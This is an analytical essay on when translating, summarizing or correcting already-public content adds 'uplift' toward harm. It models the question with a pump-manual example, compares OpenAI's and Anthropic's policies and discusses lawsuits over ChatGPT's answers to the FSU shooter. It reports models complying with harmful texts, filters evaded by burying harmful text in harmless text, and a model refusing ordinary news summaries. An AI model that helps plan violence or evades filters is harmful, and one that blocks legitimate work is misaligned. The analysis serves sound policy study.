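# When transforming already-available content counts as meaningful uplift

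## What "it is already out there" claims, and what uplift means

People often ask AI systems to work on text that already exists. They supply or name a document and ask the system to translate it, summarize it, combine it with others, change its layout or fix its mistakes. Tasks like these, whose main input is existing text or data, are transformations. Most are ordinary office work, but a few involve material that could help someone injure other people. In those cases, AI companies, courts and legislators have had to decide how much the help adds when the material was already public or already in the requester's hands. What the help adds is usually called uplift.

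Take a harmless request. A farmer has an old irrigation pump that has stopped working. The German manufacturer keeps a scan of the service manual on its website, where anyone may download it. The farmer reads no German, and the scan is crooked, with tables that break across pages. She asks an AI system to translate the manual and tidy it up. Any system should agree. Now suppose that the manual described something a person could use to hurt others. One line of reasoning, the availability argument, leads to the same answer. In its strongest form it goes like this:

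- P1. The content is public, and it will stay public whatever the AI system does.
- P2. A refusal therefore removes nothing from the world.
- P3. A transformation puts nothing new into the world either. The translated manual contains the facts of the German one and no others.
- P4. Help adds harm only if it leads to harm that would not have happened without it.
- Conclusion: complying adds no harm.

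P4 is hard to deny, and P1 to P3 are often plainly true, but they show only that the world's stock of facts stays the same. The conclusion also depends on a premise, usually unstated, that anyone who could cause harm with the transformed text would have managed it with the original. This is sometimes true. A farmer whom one AI system turns away can try another, use a free translation program, or ask a cousin in Hamburg. But the premise does not follow from P1, and whether it holds in a given case depends on the people involved and the tools they have.

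People also state P1 in two ways, as "the requester already has this text" or as "anyone could find this text", and switch between them. The possession version is about one person, and the evidence for it is usually on the screen, since she has just pasted the manual in. The text need not be public; she might have pasted a stolen document. The public version can be true of a text the requester has never seen, and it covers much more help. If the farmer only asks how to fix her pump, and the system reproduces the right page of the manual from its training data, the system has found the text for her and picked out the relevant part. OpenAI's rules for its models rely on the possession version. As Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes them in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, they allow a model to transform "restricted" content, a category that includes informational hazards.

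"Available" is also ambiguous. Theoretical availability means that the information exists somewhere the public can lawfully reach. Practical availability means that a particular person can find it, read it, recognize what matters in it and use it, with the skill, time and money she has. The gap between the two is friction, which is the time, effort, skill and exposure it takes to get from public information to a usable result. Scientists encounter this gap in their own work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al., 2026) lists, among the ways studies go wrong, data and code that a team reports as available but that nobody else can use, because the links are dead or the repository requires permissions that are never granted.

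In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. One type he lists is the attention hazard, where just drawing attention to a potent idea adds risk even though the idea is already "known".

### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that is due to the help:

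uplift = P(success with the help) − P(success at the baseline)

Success means a running pump in the farmer's case and harm in the case of the requests that worry people. The baseline is what the person could have done without the help, using whatever tools and time we assume she has.

Writers on AI use "uplift" more loosely than this. Gipiškis and colleagues found that the research organisation RAND used it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, that the UK AI Safety Institute tied it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and that OpenAI had used it for changes from one model version to the next. Gipiškis and colleagues prefer to avoid the word because it presupposes a benefit. The worry is reasonable, but uplift defined as a subtraction can be negative. If a translation swaps two part numbers and leaves the farmer worse off, her uplift is below zero.

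How much uplift a chatbot provides depends on what it is compared with. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) describes experiments in which people used ChatGPT to explore crime rates and vaccine safety. They ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who had not explored the topics, and did about as well as people who had searched the internet.

This definition uses a difference, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ratio, the performance of a person with AI divided by that of a person with only conventional tools such as search engines. Because the ratio has no units, researchers can compare it across tasks that are scored differently. If the person without AI would score zero, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for a new capability that calls for the closest scrutiny. The ratio and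 the difference can give very different impressions of the same help.

### Five stages

Someone who starts from public text has to get through five stages. She must find the text, then read it, despite any problems with language, legibility or jargon. She must select the part that applies, here the one repair procedure out of several that fits her model of pump, and correct anything wrong or missing, such as a misprinted part number. Finally, she must do the repair by hand on a real pump.

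Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their models of cyberattacks along these lines. They split an attack into steps, estimate each step's chance of success without AI, estimate it again with AI, and multiply. For the pump, take invented probabilities of 0.5 for finding, 0.2 for reading, 0.5 for selecting, 0.2 for correcting and 0.3 for carrying out:

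0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.003

That is three chances in a thousand. The translation raises "read" from 0.2 to 0.9 and leaves the rest alone:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0135

The farmer is now 4.5 times as likely to succeed. Her uplift is 0.0105, or about one percentage point. Both figures are right, but someone arguing that the help was significant would probably quote the first, and an opponent the second.

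Suppose next that nobody makes the pump's main seal any more, so that "carry out" drops from 0.3 to 0.001. Without the translation her chance is 0.00001, and with it 0.000045. The ratio is still 4.5, because both chances are multiplied by the same last stage, but the uplift has fallen from about one in a hundred to 3.5 in a hundred thousand. So we can't judge whether the help matters from the ratio alone. The worst case is an infinite ratio, which results whether a person goes from zero to one in a million or from zero to a half. The difference can also mislead, because the importance of a seemingly negligible percentage point depends on how many people try and how much damage a success does, which Murray and colleagues enter as separate factors.

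Each kind of transformation mainly affects one or two stages. A stage's probability cannot exceed 1, so its starting value limits how much even perfect help could raise it.

| Transformation | Stage | For the farmer | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling | Find, select | Brings together the manual, a parts list and the service bulletins for her model | 4 times |
| Translating | Read | Turns the German into her language | 5 times |
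| Reformatting | Read | Straightens the scan and rejoins the tables | 5 times |
| Summarizing | Select | Cuts the manual to the two pages that apply | 2 times |
| Correcting | Correct | Replaces the misprinted part number | 5 times |

Selecting is probably a bigger obstacle for someone who means harm than for the farmer, who knows which pump she owns. Bostrom describes the "vast search task" facing an adversary who must choose among countless ways of doing damage.

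None of the five helps much with "carry out". That stage depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions leave out and people usually learn by doing or from others. If an AI system made the four paper stages perfect, the farmer's chance would rise a hundredfold, to 0.3, but no higher.

Gains at different stages multiply, so it is risky to judge requests one at a time. Suppose the system corrects the manual, raising "correct" from 0.2 to 0.8. That alone raises the farmer's chance of success from 0.003 to 0.012, an uplift of 0.9 percentage points. The translation alone added about one point. Together they raise her chance to 0.054, an uplift of 5.1 points, which is more than two and a half times the sum of the separate gains. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. The translation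 (4.5) and the correction (4) each fall below that ratio, but their combined ratio is 18.

### When the stages depend on each other

These sums treat the stages as independent, which rests on two assumptions that are not quite true. The first is that people who get through one stage are no more or less likely than others to get through the next. The second is that help with one stage doesn't change the odds at the others.

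Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier steps, so that 0.2 for "correct" means the chance among people who have already succeeded at finding, reading and selecting. Murray and colleagues condition their estimates this way. Multiplying averages taken over everybody is a mistake. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* gives the example of Sally Clark, an English mother tried for murdering her two babies. A paediatrician took the rate of cot death in families like hers, about one in 8,500, and multiplied it by itself to get one in 73 million. He assumed that two children of the same parents could share no cause of death. The jury convicted her in 1999, and a court overturned the conviction in 2003.

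In the pump example, the shared cause is skill. Suppose the 20 people in 100 who can read the German manual are mostly engineers, and would catch the misprint with a probability of 0.6, while the other 80 would catch it with a probability of 0.1. The averages are still 0.2 for reading and 0.2 for correcting, but the people who can read the German are now also better at correcting, so the baseline is 0.009 instead of 0.003. The translation lets another 70 people read the manual, but most of them miss the misprint, so the chance of success rises only to about 0.014. That is 1.6 times the baseline instead of 4.5 times, and a gain of half a percentage point instead of one. This counts in favour of the availability argument, because the people who most need a translation may be the ones who would fail later anyway.

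Dependence between steps can also increase uplift. In some of the attack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper to Murray and colleagues' methodology, early steps such as reconnaissance can hardly fail, but the quality of their results varies widely, so the models have to represent AI help with those steps as better odds at later ones. In the farmer's case, a clear translation might make the misprint obvious. If it raises "correct" from 0.2 to 0.4 as well as raising "read", the farmer's chance reaches 0.027, nine times the baseline.

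Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* raises a more general complaint about calculations like these, which is that a writer can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages and giving each a middling probability. In his example, the forecaster Nate Silver named six stages in 2015 between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, put each at 50%, and arrived at 2%. Several readers replied, reasonably, that multiplying probabilities is not itself a fallacy, and one recalled that the top forecasters in a large prediction tournament did it all the time. Still, anyone could lower the farmer's 0.003 by dividing the repair into more steps, so it seems wise to put little weight on the figure itself and more on how it changes when the probability of a single stage changes.

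Yudkowsky's other warning, that people forget alternative routes, also applies to the availability argument. Suppose a forum thread in the farmer's own language gives her a separate 0.01 chance of fixing the pump. Her chance that at least one route works is 1 − (1 − 0.003) × (1 − 0.01), or about 0.013, and the translation raises it to about 0.023. The uplift is still one percentage point, but the ratio drops from 4.5 to 1.8. If a free translation program would already have raised the probability for "read" to 0.85, the AI system's version adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the availability argument is right or nearly right.

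The translation gives the farmer more uplift if she already has the manual. "Find" then goes from 0.5 to 1, which doubles her chance without help to 0.006. With the translation, her chance is 0.027. The ratio is unchanged, but the uplift is now 2.1 percentage points, twice as much as for somebody who might never have found the manual.

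## OpenAI's rule for text the user supplies, and Anthropic's alternative

OpenAI has written a version of the availability argument into its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The spec prohibits models from generating "restricted" content, which includes information hazards (such as detailed steps for making a weapon) and sensitive personal data. This rule has no exception for research or history, but it has one for transformations. If a user pastes restricted content into the conversation and asks for limited work on it, the model should comply. OpenAI's examples of such work are translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving the grammar.

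OpenAI's rule depends on who supplied the text. A model may not produce a dangerous recipe backwards, in cipher or in another language, because OpenAI treats these as equivalent to the recipe itself. But the model may translate such a recipe if the user supplies it. This exception doesn't cover sexual content involving minors, which models may not transform even when the user supplies it.

This wording dates from October 27, 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document at least three times since. The December 2025 and August 2026 entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* cover guidance for teenagers, a few other topics, and small edits that the company did not itemize. Neither entry mentions transformations. A larger revision on October 29, 2026 reorganized the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in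 *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found a great deal moved or reworded, but he judged the result "philosophically and practically similar". OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have reversed the transformation rule, though the exact wording may well have changed.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's main argument for its rule is that if the user already has access to a piece of content, "the incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal". The company adds that many simpler tools can encode, format, spell-check or translate text, and that people have many legitimate reasons to ask for this, such as content moderation and annotation.

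Already having the text does not by itself make the uplift "minimal". The farmer who has her German pump manual still can't read it. In the earlier figures, a translation was worth twice as much to her as to somebody who might never have found the manual, so proof that a person has the text can be a reason to expect more uplift. On the other hand, someone who has tracked down an obscure technical document can probably read it, in which case a translation adds little. But that is a guess about the person's skill, and it fails when the document was easy to find on a popular forum.

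The point about other tools is much better. If a free program translates the manual well, the AI system adds almost nothing. But suppose the crooked scan and broken tables make the free program fail about half the time, so that it raises the farmer's chance of reading the manual only to 0.4 instead of 0.85. Her chance of a working pump is then 0.012 without the AI system and 0.027 with it. The AI system adds 1.5 percentage points, ten times what it adds when the free program works well. So whether the reason holds depends on how well the free program translates that particular document.

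OpenAI's list of jobs that simpler tools can do also leaves out some of the jobs it permits, including summarizing, paraphrasing and classifying. A spell-checker, for example, cannot pick out the two pages of a manual that apply to one model of pump. The case for treating a summary as low risk therefore rests mostly on the user already having the text, which is weak evidence, as we have just seen.

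The legitimate uses are evidence of benefits, but not of the size of the harm. A moderator who can't read the language of a threatening post needs a translation before she can decide whether to remove it. An annotator sorting thousands of hateful messages needs a system that will process them. OpenAI's own examples include a user who wants to ask in German whether cannabis is legal locally and where to get it, and another who wants an alumni directory turned into a spreadsheet. Refusing requests like these mostly annoys people who meant no harm.

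It can also break their products. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, the maker of a news app complains that Apple's model often refuses to summarize articles from major outlets, even in a mode meant to relax the filters for this kind of task. One refusal cited "unsafe content" about a political figure's potential influence. We can't tell from one developer's complaint how often this happens, but it shows that a system that reacts to the subject of a text can refuse ordinary news, much of which is about unpleasant subjects.

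However, OpenAI has no "good cause" exception that would let a model supply new restricted material to a researcher. Refusing the researcher would make little sense if a legitimate purpose were enough by itself, so the case for the transformation rule has to rest on the claim that transformation adds little harm.

### The limits on the exception

Under OpenAI's exception, the model may only output material drawn from the user's own input. It may not add disallowed content, refine dangerous details, create or infer missing parts, or clarify or correct instructions meant for harmful or illicit activities. It also may not use a link, reference or title from the user to fetch the content. The exception covers only information, so describing a prohibited action as a translation does not allow the model to carry it out.

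Most of these limits fit the possession argument, since a user whose manual has a missing page or a misprinted part number doesn't have that page or the correct number. But OpenAI would not let the model supply the missing page if its content were dangerous, even if anyone could download it from the manufacturer's website. So the company accepts that a transformation can add uplift by giving someone a detail that is already public.

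The ban on clarifying is a bigger concession, because clarifying an instruction makes it easier to follow without necessarily adding any facts. Translation does the same for a person who can't read the original, usually to a far greater degree. If clarifying a procedure can be too dangerous for a model to do, then the fact that the user already has the text can't be what makes translating it safe.

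The ban on fetching is the weakest barrier. Anyone with a working link can open the page, copy the text and paste it in within perhaps ten seconds, though a user with only a title may have to search hard for the text. The ban mainly makes users prove that they have the text.

The farmer's figures can be used to check whether the line at least separates help that adds little from help that adds a lot. In the table below, she already has the manual and receives only one kind of help in each case. The translation raises "read" to 0.9, the summary is perfect, and the correction raises "correct" from 0.2 to 0.8. The last two columns give the added chance of success in percentage points.

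| Help | OpenAI's rule, if the content were dangerous | No other way to read German | Free program already raises "read" to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Permitted | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Summary | Permitted | 0.6 | 2.55 |
| Correction | Barred | 1.8 | 7.65 |

When the farmer has no other tool, the permitted translation adds slightly more than the barred correction. Once she has a decent free program, the correction adds about fifty times as much as the translation, and OpenAI's distinction looks sensible. So the availability of other tools is what justifies treating translation and correction differently. It doesn't offer the same justification for summarizing, which becomes more valuable once she can read the text. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them, because help with one stage is worth more when the other stages are already easy.

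The line is also hard for a model to follow in practice. A translator who meets an ambiguous term has to decide what it means, and so clarifies it. If a digit in a table is smudged, the model must either leave a gap or infer the digit. Correcting the grammar of a garbled instruction may also repair the instruction. A model that translates well probably does some of this without being asked, and a model that translates better will do more of it.

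### Phone numbers

For personal information, OpenAI rejects the availability argument. Models must not hand over private or sensitive details about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". A model may give a user in Toronto the phone number of the mayor's office but not the mayor's own cell number. In another example, a user asks for the emails, home addresses, phone numbers and Social Security numbers of everyone at a company called Acme. In the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the model starts by collecting names from professional networking sites, guessing email addresses and testing which ones bounce, and then looking up home addresses on the city's property map. Much of this information is public, but the model would be finding and compiling it, and OpenAI evidently thinks that help is worth withholding.

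By contrast, when a user uploads the alumni directory as a PDF and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should make one. The two answers are consistent if the user already having the text is a reason to help, but the text being publicly available is not. Yet a spreadsheet is easier to use than a PDF for both a reunion organizer and a phone scammer, and the people in the directory have no say in who uploads it.

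There is a fair argument for being stricter about finding phone numbers than about finding technical documents. A phone number takes no skill to use, so a model that finds one has done nearly all the work, whereas a reader with a technical procedure still has several stages to go. That would justify a difference in degree, but OpenAI's ban on information hazards also covers detailed hazardous procedures that are already public. OpenAI seems to accept the availability argument when the user already has the text, but to reject it nearly everywhere when the text is merely public.

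### Anthropic's thousand senders

Anthropic's corresponding document for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution* (January 21, 2026). Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude. Outside a short list of absolute prohibitions, Anthropic asks Claude to use judgement where OpenAI has a rule. Claude is meant to weigh several factors, including how much its help adds to what is freely available, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the request is for step-by-step instructions or general information.

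Claude usually cannot tell who is asking, so Anthropic wants it to think of a reply as a policy. This means imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message, say 1,000 people, and choosing the best reply across the whole group. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand could misuse them. Other tasks are fine even if most senders mean ill, because they could do little harm.

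Suppose that 1,000 people paste in the same German document, which describes something that could hurt others, and ask for a translation. Say 995 of them are moderators, researchers or merely curious, and five mean harm. If those five have the farmer's chances and no other way to read German, the translation adds 2.1 percentage points to each one's chance, which comes to one extra success in about 9,500 requests. If they have the good free program, it is one in about 133,000. Should "success" mean a few broken windows, Claude ought to translate in either case. Should it mean several deaths, few people would accept the first figure, and they could reasonably argue about the second. (How much harm follows in total also depends on how many such requests a system receives.)

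Under OpenAI's rule, the model translates in all of these cases unless someone has indicated a harmful purpose. The thousand-sender exercise considers more of what matters, but it needs information that nobody has. Claude would have to estimate, often from a single message, what share of the senders mean harm, how good their other tools are and how bad the outcome would be. OpenAI notes that a model often lacks the context to judge this kind of misuse, and leaves that job to monitoring and blocking elsewhere in its systems. A fixed rule is easier to predict and check, and a moderator can rely on it, but it treats a document about picking locks the same as one about killing crowds.

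The companies also differ over text that the user hasn't supplied. When someone asks for a hazardous procedure that is already in print, Anthropic counts its availability as a reason to answer, while OpenAI does not. For Anthropic, the severity of the harm can easily outweigh that reason. Anthropic also gives less weight than OpenAI to whether the user already has the text, because pasting in a document changes only one of the things that Claude should weigh.

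### Character

When someone asks for harmful step-by-step instructions that are easy to find, Claude's help adds little, which Anthropic counts in favour of answering. But Anthropic still wants Claude to be more hesitant about such requests, because giving the instructions without hesitation would be out of character for Claude. Proof that the steps are on the first page of search results would therefore address the concern about uplift but not the one about character.

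OpenAI reasons in a similar way about illicit intent. In one of its examples, a user who wants help building a spherical bomb asks for the volume of a sphere with a radius of one metre. The formula is in any school geometry book, so answering would provide almost no uplift. OpenAI says the model should still refuse, because helping "would be an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". If the user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb without suggesting that he means to build it, the model should calculate it.

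Refusing because a user has stated a harmful purpose must be justified on grounds other than uplift. A thousand people who announce that they are building a bomb surely include more dangerous people than a thousand who don't, but if the help provides no uplift, it provides none to the dangerous people either. One argument for refusing is that most of us would think badly of a shop assistant who cheerfully helped a customer after hearing what the purchase was for, even if the shop next door sold the same thing. However, the refusal may protect nobody, and a user can usually get round it by leaving out the purpose. Either way, such a refusal is no evidence that the help would have made anyone more dangerous.

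### Nine models and 1,357 harmful texts

Models don't always follow their written rules, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested nine models on requests of this sort. They had an "uncensored" model, trained to comply with every request, write harmful questions, and kept 50 in each of ten categories. The same model then wrote five answers to each question. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful, and the researchers used those as the test texts, which averaged about 311 tokens (roughly 200 English words).

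The researchers combined the texts with nine ordinary tasks. Translating, polishing and summarizing depend mostly on the user's text. Extending a text, explaining it and writing a story from it also draw on the model's own knowledge. The remaining tasks, such as writing posts on the same topic, depend mainly on that knowledge. The moderation classifier labelled the responses, and the researchers compared classifiers with human judgement on a sample of 600. It did about as well as other classifiers that were right roughly 80% of the time, so the resulting rates are approximate.

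Averaged over the nine models, translation produced a harmful response for 51.2% of the texts. The models differed widely. Qwen3, the second most compliant, gave harmful responses on an average of 3.9 of the nine tasks per text, and Llama 3 on fewer than 0.2. Tasks that depended heavily on the supplied text were more likely to produce harmful responses. Explicitly telling the models to run a safety check substantially reduced harmful responses. Separate filters were easy to get past. Mixing the harmful text into a longer harmless one cut the detection rates of four of them by at least 25 percentage points.

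The experiment measures compliance. A faithful translation of a text that a classifier has flagged will tend to be flagged too, so the translation figure roughly counts how often the models did as the user asked. Nobody tried to use the translations for anything, and there was no comparison group with a free translation program. The same 51.2% could occur with a great deal of uplift or with none. Uplift hardly applies to some of the texts, since graphic violence, the category most likely to produce harmful responses, need not teach the reader how to do anything.

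Chu and colleagues also count it as a failure when a model does what OpenAI's rule often requires. They hold the models to the standard of a conscientious human translator, and point out that the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters requires its members to refuse material that could harm the public interest. A translator who turns down such a job presumably does so whether or not a colleague would take it. This is the earlier argument from character, applied to a whole profession, and a person can accept it without believing that refusals prevent much harm.

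The way the researchers made their test texts lends some support to OpenAI's point about other tools. They used a small uncensored model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while leading models have many times more. Someone whose request ChatGPT or Claude refuses could try a model like that. The experiment did not test how well it would translate a crooked scan of a technical manual.

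## The Florida State University shooting and the "public sources" defence

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two men and wounded several other people at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student there, and later obtained records of his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has publicly defended ChatGPT's answers with the availability argument, saying that the same information was on the public internet. Apart from some photographs, Ikner seems to have supplied only questions, so ChatGPT found and selected the information rather than translating a document he had pasted in.

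No trial has tested the claims about those conversations. PBS reports that Ikner has pleaded not guilty, and *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026) reports that his trial will not start until June 2027. Most of what the public knows about the chats comes from prosecutors' summaries and a lawsuit by one victim's widow. Her complaint is one side's account, though it quotes several of ChatGPT's replies.

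### The investigation and the lawsuits

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI on April 21, 2026, after prosecutors reviewed the chat logs. OpenAI spokeswoman Kate Waters responded that ChatGPT had given factual answers, using information that "could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She added that OpenAI had shared information with the police on its own initiative.

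Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The Florida Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), cites the state's rule that someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Under such a rule, it hardly matters whether the advice was secret. A friend who knowingly tells a gunman when a building will be full can't excuse herself by saying that he could have looked it up. But the law normally convicts a human helper only if she meant to help with the crime, so a receptionist who gives the same answer to a stranger has done nothing wrong. The comparison with a person therefore depends on what ChatGPT or OpenAI knew, which Waters's statement about public sources doesn't address. Uthmeier's subpoena addresses it by demanding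 OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes, along with lists of staff.

The widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court on May 10, 2026. Her husband, Tiru Chabba, worked for the food-service company Aramark and was visiting the campus. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI negligently built a product that kept Ikner talking when it should have refused, interrupted him or alerted a human. She expects OpenAI to claim immunity under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content, but argues that the law does not apply because ChatGPT composes its own answers. Her argument is in some tension with the public-sources defence. ChatGPT looks more like the services that the law protects if it merely passed on what others had published, but if it composed something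 new for Ikner, "it was already public" describes what he received less well.

Florida then sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on June 1, becoming the first state to sue over ChatGPT's design, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). In July, two more plaintiffs sued the company and Altman over the shooting, in Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) and Askins's complaint of the same title. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another federal suit in August, according to Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026).

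In September 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Joshi's case. The company argued that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The two sides were still arguing over the motion in mid-October.

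A federal judge has sent Florida's own civil suit back to state court, according to Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. On September 28, Attorney General Uthmeier asked for an order that would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The criminal investigation was still open on September 8, when Rohrer (2026), in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*, reported that Uthmeier wanted new laws. He may doubt that existing laws cover chatbots, or he may just want heavier penalties.

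### What Ikner could have found without ChatGPT

Whether information is practically available depends on who is looking for it. Ikner was a student at the university and had months to look. His stepmother was a sheriff's deputy, and investigators say the gunman used her former service weapon. A stranger with no guns, no knowledge of the campus and only one afternoon would have had a very different baseline.

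According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused shooter on guns, ammunition, and the place and time to find the most people. Joshi's complaint gives more detail, and the three kinds of question lead to rather different conclusions about uplift.

Joshi alleges that Ikner uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns, and that ChatGPT identified them and explained how to use them. Gun makers put their manuals online for free, and many videos show beginners how to handle common models. But to look up a manual, a person has to know which gun he has. ChatGPT could identify the gun from a photograph, give a short answer for that gun alone, and explain again if he was still confused. An image search, or the maker's name on the gun, would probably have led him to most of the same information. He may also have learned some of this at home, which would make the answers even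 less useful to him.

Speed could matter more at the last minute, when someone may not have the patience to read a manual. Joshi alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT how to operate a shotgun after he had parked beside the student union, just before the attack. But by her account, the shotgun then failed to fire, and he went back for a handgun. So the help he received closest to the attack, which was perhaps also the most tailored to his situation, was followed by a failure. Nobody outside the case can tell whether ChatGPT's instructions were wrong, he misapplied them or the gun malfunctioned.

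Shops and manufacturers describe what each type of ammunition is for, and hobbyists debate it at length. Joshi reports that Ikner asked whether one gun could fire ammunition meant for another, and that ChatGPT warned him of the danger to the gun and the shooter. A search would very likely have turned up the same warning. A conversation adds more when a person doesn't know that he has made a mistake, because the system can point it out before he thinks to ask. The system can also choose for him, whereas someone who searches has to decide which of many opinions written for hunters and target shooters apply to him. "Advised him on ammunition" could mean that ChatGPT weighed the options for Ikner's purpose, making that decision for him, or that it only listed what each product is sold for, which is about as much as a shop's website does.

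The defence looks strongest for the question about busy times. Ikner asked when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT gave typical hours and mentioned a regular event. Online maps show how crowded many public places are at each hour, and universities advertise their events. He was also a student there and could have learned when the building filled up by walking past it at lunchtime. The answer probably told him almost nothing he couldn't see for himself, though it sounds terrible in a court filing.

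Joshi quotes another reply that fits OpenAI's description less well. Ikner asked how many deaths it takes for a school shooting to make national news. ChatGPT said there was no official threshold, then offered a rough one. Someone searching for this would have found reports of past shootings, and perhaps some research on news coverage, but might have had to work out the number himself. The reply taught no skill and would not make an attack easier to carry out, but it could make one worse by giving a person who wanted attention a number to aim for.

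For all of these questions, the confidence of the answer may also have had an effect, because a person may hesitate less after reading one clear paragraph than after reading five forum posts that disagree. This is plausible, but there is no evidence about whether it happened with Ikner.

FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* noted in May that investigators had not publicly described the full interactions, and that nobody knew how far the replies had influenced the suspect, if at all. The full replies would show the exact wording, the order and timing, and any warnings or refusals that the summaries leave out. Even complete chat logs, though, would not show what he had already looked up elsewhere or learned from other people. Uplift is the difference between what he could do with ChatGPT's help and what he could have done without it, so estimating it would also require his search history and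 some idea of what he would have done if ChatGPT had refused.

### Las Vegas, and a test with maps

OpenAI had given a similar defence before. On January 1, 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself just before the blast, which left seven other people with minor injuries. The following week, Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning, asking about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him already public information and warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

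The defence is stronger here than in Florida. State websites explain fireworks law, ammunition makers publish how fast their bullets travel, and shops sell explosive targets to recreational shooters. A Special Forces soldier also probably did not need a chatbot to understand any of this. For the questions that police listed, ChatGPT seems to have saved Livelsberger only a few searches, although the sheriff called its use a game-changer.

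In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of how chatbots respond to users who seem to be planning violence. OpenAI responded by distinguishing advice on weapons, which it said ChatGPT had refused, from addresses or maps, which ChatGPT had given. The distinction has some merit, because nearly everyone who asks for a school's address has an ordinary reason, such as dropping off a child, and any map website will supply it. But an address is as easy to use as the phone numbers that OpenAI's rules treat strictly.

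The distinction doesn't help OpenAI much in Florida either, because it would cover the answer about busy times, which resembles a map, but not the answers about guns and ammunition. ChatGPT may well have become stricter in the year between the shooting and the test. This test, like the nine-model experiment by Chu and colleagues, also measures compliance rather than uplift.

### Capability, cause and duty

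Waters treats the fact that the information was public as if it settled whether OpenAI had any responsibility. That fact is relevant to whether ChatGPT's answers made Ikner more capable. It is less directly relevant to whether they caused the deaths, and hardly relevant to whether OpenAI should have acted on signs of what he intended.

OpenAI's "public sources" defence is probably right about the busy times and mostly right about the rest, when judged by how much the answers added to this requester's capability. The most likely exception is the help with the guns themselves, if he really was a beginner and got that help when he had no time to look elsewhere.

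Cause is harder, because it concerns what has already happened. American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Go back to the farmer and her pump, and suppose that she got the translation and the pump now runs. Did the translation make the difference? Her chance was 0.003 without it and 0.0135 with it. If the translation never spoils a repair that would otherwise have worked, the probability that it made the difference is

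(0.0135 − 0.003) / 0.0135 = 0.78

So the translation probably caused the repair, even though it added only about one percentage point to her chance beforehand. With the forum thread as another route, her chances become about 0.013 without the translation and 0.023 with it, and the probability that the translation caused the repair falls to 0.44. The uplift is still about one percentage point, but the translation no longer passes the test. The difference between the two chances matters most when a company is deciding whether to help, while the ratio matters most after the harm is done and has to exceed two to pass the test.

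If someone had at least an even chance of succeeding without help, no information could pass this test, because his chance could not more than double. A person who had guns, knew the campus and was already determined to attack probably had such a chance, so it is hard to argue that the facts ChatGPT provided caused the shooting itself.

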